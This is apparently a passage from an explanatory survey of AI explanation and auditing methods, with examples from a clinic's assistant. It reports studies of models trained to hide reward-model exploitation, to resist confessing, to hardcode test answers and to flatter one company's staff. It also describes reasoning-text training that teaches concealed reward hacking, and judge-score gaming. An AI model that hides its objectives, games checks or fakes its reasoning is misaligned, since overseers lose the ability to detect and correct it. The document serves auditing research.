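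| What the investigator saw | Accurate reasons | No reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching, a form of attribution | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching scores each field by tracing its influence through the network, so it needs access to the model's internal workings. It helped regardless of what the model had learned to say. Stated reasons helped most when they were accurate and seem to have done slight harm when they weren't, although each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

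Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about a new decision, beyond what past decisions, stated reasons and the new input already reveal. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

If *I* is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units, as in the formula), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, *I* is zero and looking inside adds nothing.

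The experiment can't show how often real models give misleading reasons, because the team trained its models to give them. Those models also gave their reasons after the decision, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it.

Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. A check that worked on one model may therefore not work on its successor. Training on the reasoning text can also reduce monitorability. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions a bad plan, the model may learn to hack the reward by carrying out the plan without mentioning it.

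The clinic can run its own test by adding "this patient has complained before" to half of its test messages. If the replies to those messages are more cautious but the reasoning never mentions the complaint, the reasoning is leaving out something that affected the replies.

### Internal analysis

Researchers use internal analysis to find out what a model represents while it works and which of those representations affect its output. Sparse autoencoders, which also underlie one of the readable reward models, turn the internal state into a list of features. The logit lens converts the state at a middle layer into words as if it came from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal state.

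In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It corrects the logit lens for changes in representations from layer to layer, which makes it work better on early layers. The team reports finding a part of the internal state, in a band of middle layers, whose contents the model can report, as Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the small share of brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Even if that comparison fails, an auditor could benefit from the lens, because a readout in words is easier to check than a list of numbers. But computation outside that part may still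 affect the model's replies.

A separate group has since tested the Jacobian lens as an audit tool, alongside three older techniques. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made 96 more models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies.

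Models that behaved alike were not equally easy to interpret. For every technique, success depended on the training method, the quirk and the type of model. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a model's ordinary preference training, often produced models that were harder to interpret than those given the quirk afterwards. The distilled models were generally much harder still. The main tests also compared each model with a copy from before the quirk was added, an advantage that an outside auditor may lack. The models had about a billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems, but they weaken any claim that rests on one way of planting a quirk.

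Finding a representation also doesn't show that the model uses it. Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the scores each tool gave the fields. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field mattered to the decision explained only a further 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Similarly, a lens might show that the clinic's assistant represents a patient's age without showing that age affects the reply. Steering the representation can test whether it does, and can also correct the assistant's behaviour, but this requires specialists with access to the model.

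### Rules and examples

A rule explanation is a short decision tree that imitates a more complicated model. An example is "if the chest pain is new and the patient is over 50, mark the message urgent". The explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the model on new cases.

An example explanation shows a similar case whose outcome is known. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the example for its differences from the case at hand, as property valuers do. For example, a house worth $500,000 might be 500 square feet smaller than the one being valued and three miles closer to the centre. If 1,000 square feet add $20,000 and each mile from the centre takes off $5,000, the valuer adds $10,000 and subtracts $15,000, which gives $495,000. (The paper prints $505,000, apparently by mistake.) Linear adjustments are inaccurate when the model's predictions are nonlinear,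 so the method adjusts in small steps that follow those predictions. In the paper's tests, the adjusted examples represented the model more faithfully than unadjusted ones did. The method suits a table of house features better than a reply about sleeping pills, because nobody knows how much to adjust for one more sentence about withdrawal.

| Method | Question it answers | Is it faithful? | Who can use it? | Does it support correction? |
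|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value score on a finished reply | How well does this conduct meet a stated value? | It describes conduct and leaves the cause open | Anyone who understands the criteria | Yes, as a weight or a training target, though training may game it |
| SHAP and LIME | Which parts of the input moved the output? | Approximately | People who know what the inputs mean | Indirectly, by showing what to repair |
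| Chain of thought | What reasons did the model write? | Sometimes | Anyone who can follow the text | It can stop an action in time |
| Internal analysis | What does the model represent and use? | Only if changing the representation changes the output | Specialists with access to the model | Yes, through steering |
| Rules | What simple procedure imitates the model? | Where the two agree on new cases | People who can read a decision tree | Yes, if edits change the model |
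| Examples | Which known case is this like? | Less so as the cases differ more | Most people | Rarely |

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test these methods by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave teams clues to the objective. The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages, so the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered more.

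Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. They built 56 target models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. The investigator tried each tool 16 times on each target and could submit up to ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, so the success rates overstate how often the investigator could have named the behaviour with confidence.

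With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Behavioural tools raised the success rate most, with the best reaching 58.0%. In that one, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on targets with stronger training against confession.

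Two of the hidden behaviours show what each kind of evidence can add. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of them, the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat. It succeeded in 8 when sparse autoencoder features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy, and in 15 with one of the behavioural tools. Other targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. But when it made the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one target and 14 on another. The target had reproduced its training data, so the behavioural test gave the investigator a clue it could otherwise have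 got only with access to that data.

The investigator sometimes failed to use a good clue. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The features pointed to the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating.

Of the tools compared here, Petri, the automated auditor, is the closest to a value audit. Summaries of its transcripts lowered overall success to 30.9%, but raised detection of one habit, deferring to users who are wrong, from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, and nobody wrote them with these 14 behaviours in mind. A library of value measures has the same limit, since a candour score averaged over all users would hardly change if a model flattered only one company's staff.

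### What people do with explanations

People often find explanations helpful even when their decisions don't improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore measures an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. It compares the improvement people achieve with the largest improvement an ideal reasoner could achieve using the same information.

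An explanation computed only from a model's input and output provably adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. The same is true of a value score computed from a patient's message and the assistant's reply. The score is useful because nurses aren't ideal reasoners and can't read a thousand replies a day. A readout from inside the model can add information, because two models may produce the same reply from different internal states.

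Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the intervals for these effects overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanations' content. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Those explanations contained little that people weren't already using, and the team says a pilot without explanations could have revealed this in advance.

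The third test imitated an alignment audit. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human reader, had to decide whether a model had learned from toxic comments, with the help of one to five sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they improved accuracy by only 2 points, and five improved it by 4. The result shows that a reader can have the evidence and fail to use it, though the test didn't measure how well people would do.

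The form of an explanation also affects how well people can predict an AI's decisions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a decision tree (rules), some from a list of weights and some from both. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wine, people predicting from memory did better if they had learned weights (72.3%) than rules (63.9%). When people were asked to change one attribute of a wine to get a different classification, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. A patient who wants to know what would have changed an AI's reply faces a similar task. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so these figures describe the more capable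 half of the volunteers.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people change a model by editing its explanation. They divided 43 students into three groups. One group could read a decision tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could edit it with suggestions from the AI.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's heart disease decisions, with the tree visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
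| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data matching the guidelines students received | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

The editors understood the AI better partly because they were predicting rules they had written themselves. The team had also deliberately given students guidelines that conflicted with the AI's training, and the overall difference between groups in the last row was not statistically significant. Still, the fall in the second row is a reason for caution in the clinic, because patients who could rewrite the criteria for respect might understand the assistant much better but make its medical advice worse.

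### Whether value scores suit people who aren't experts

None of these experiments compares people given value scores with people given explanations for the same task. The usual argument for value scores is that they concern things people care about. A patient can say whether she wants more choice, but not whether she wants more of a numbered feature such as feature 4,112. Chen and colleagues found indirect support for this argument when they watched 14 students write rules before the main study. Most of the students preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones they had been offered.

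People can also misunderstand a familiar word without noticing, as with the "Respect" slider for X. Someone who misreads "respect: 0.25" may feel sure of her reading, whereas someone confused by a SHAP chart probably knows she is confused. So value scores plausibly help people say what they want from a system, but it remains to be shown that the scores help them predict what it will do or catch its mistakes.

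The clinic could test this with its own nurses. They would all review the same 100 replies, 20 of which other clinicians had already judged unsafe or disrespectful. The clinic would randomly assign each nurse to see value scores, the assistant's written reasoning, both, or neither. It would then compare how many of the 20 each group caught, how many good replies each group wrongly rejected, and how long the reviews took.

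### A good score from a bad process

Critics of value scores can object that a system may score well for the wrong reasons. Suppose one assistant explains how to taper off a drug because the drug can be tapered, and another does so because the patient wrote politely. If every test message is polite and concerns a drug that can be tapered, both assistants score 1.0. The models with planted quirks are another example, since they behaved almost alike but differed internally.

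The objection is correct, and how much it matters depends on which cases the audit includes. If the audit included a few rude messages, the two assistants would get different scores. But somebody has to think of testing rudeness, and perfect scores give no reason to. Attribution or internal analysis might, by showing that politeness affects the reply. Explanations can also miss the effect of politeness. A chain of thought may cite the drug when politeness determined the reply, and a decision tree may match the model on every polite message but not on rude ones.

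### One pattern, checked by several methods

Suppose the clinic finds that replies average 0.70 for respect when the patient is under 60 and 0.45 when the patient is over 75. The auditor reads the assistant's reasoning for the low-scoring replies, and most of it mentions the risk of drug interactions. That would be a good medical reason, because older patients tend to take more drugs. But in the attribution results, the patient's stated age contributes more than her list of drugs to whether the reply offers a second option.

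The two methods disagree, so the auditor runs an experiment. She sends each of 200 messages twice, giving the patient's age as 45 and then as 78. In 46 pairs, only the 45-year-old gets a second option, and in 4 pairs only the 78-year-old does. If age made no difference, those 50 pairs would split about evenly, so the written reasoning is incomplete. Nurses read the 46 pairs and decide that age was a sound medical reason for the difference in 12 of them, which leaves 34 that need an explanation.

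The developer finds a feature inside the model that responds to descriptions of frailty. Suppressing it brings back the second option in 25 of the 34 cases, so the feature is a cause but probably not the only one. The developer then searches the training data and finds many comparisons in which raters preferred replies that told older people to ask a relative. The developer replaces those comparisons, retrains the assistant, and checks that safety hasn't fallen.

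The auditor then repeats both the scoring and the paired test on new messages. If the average scores have evened out but the 45-year-olds still get options that the 78-year-olds don't, the assistant has probably learned to write older patients replies that get high scores from the judge model.
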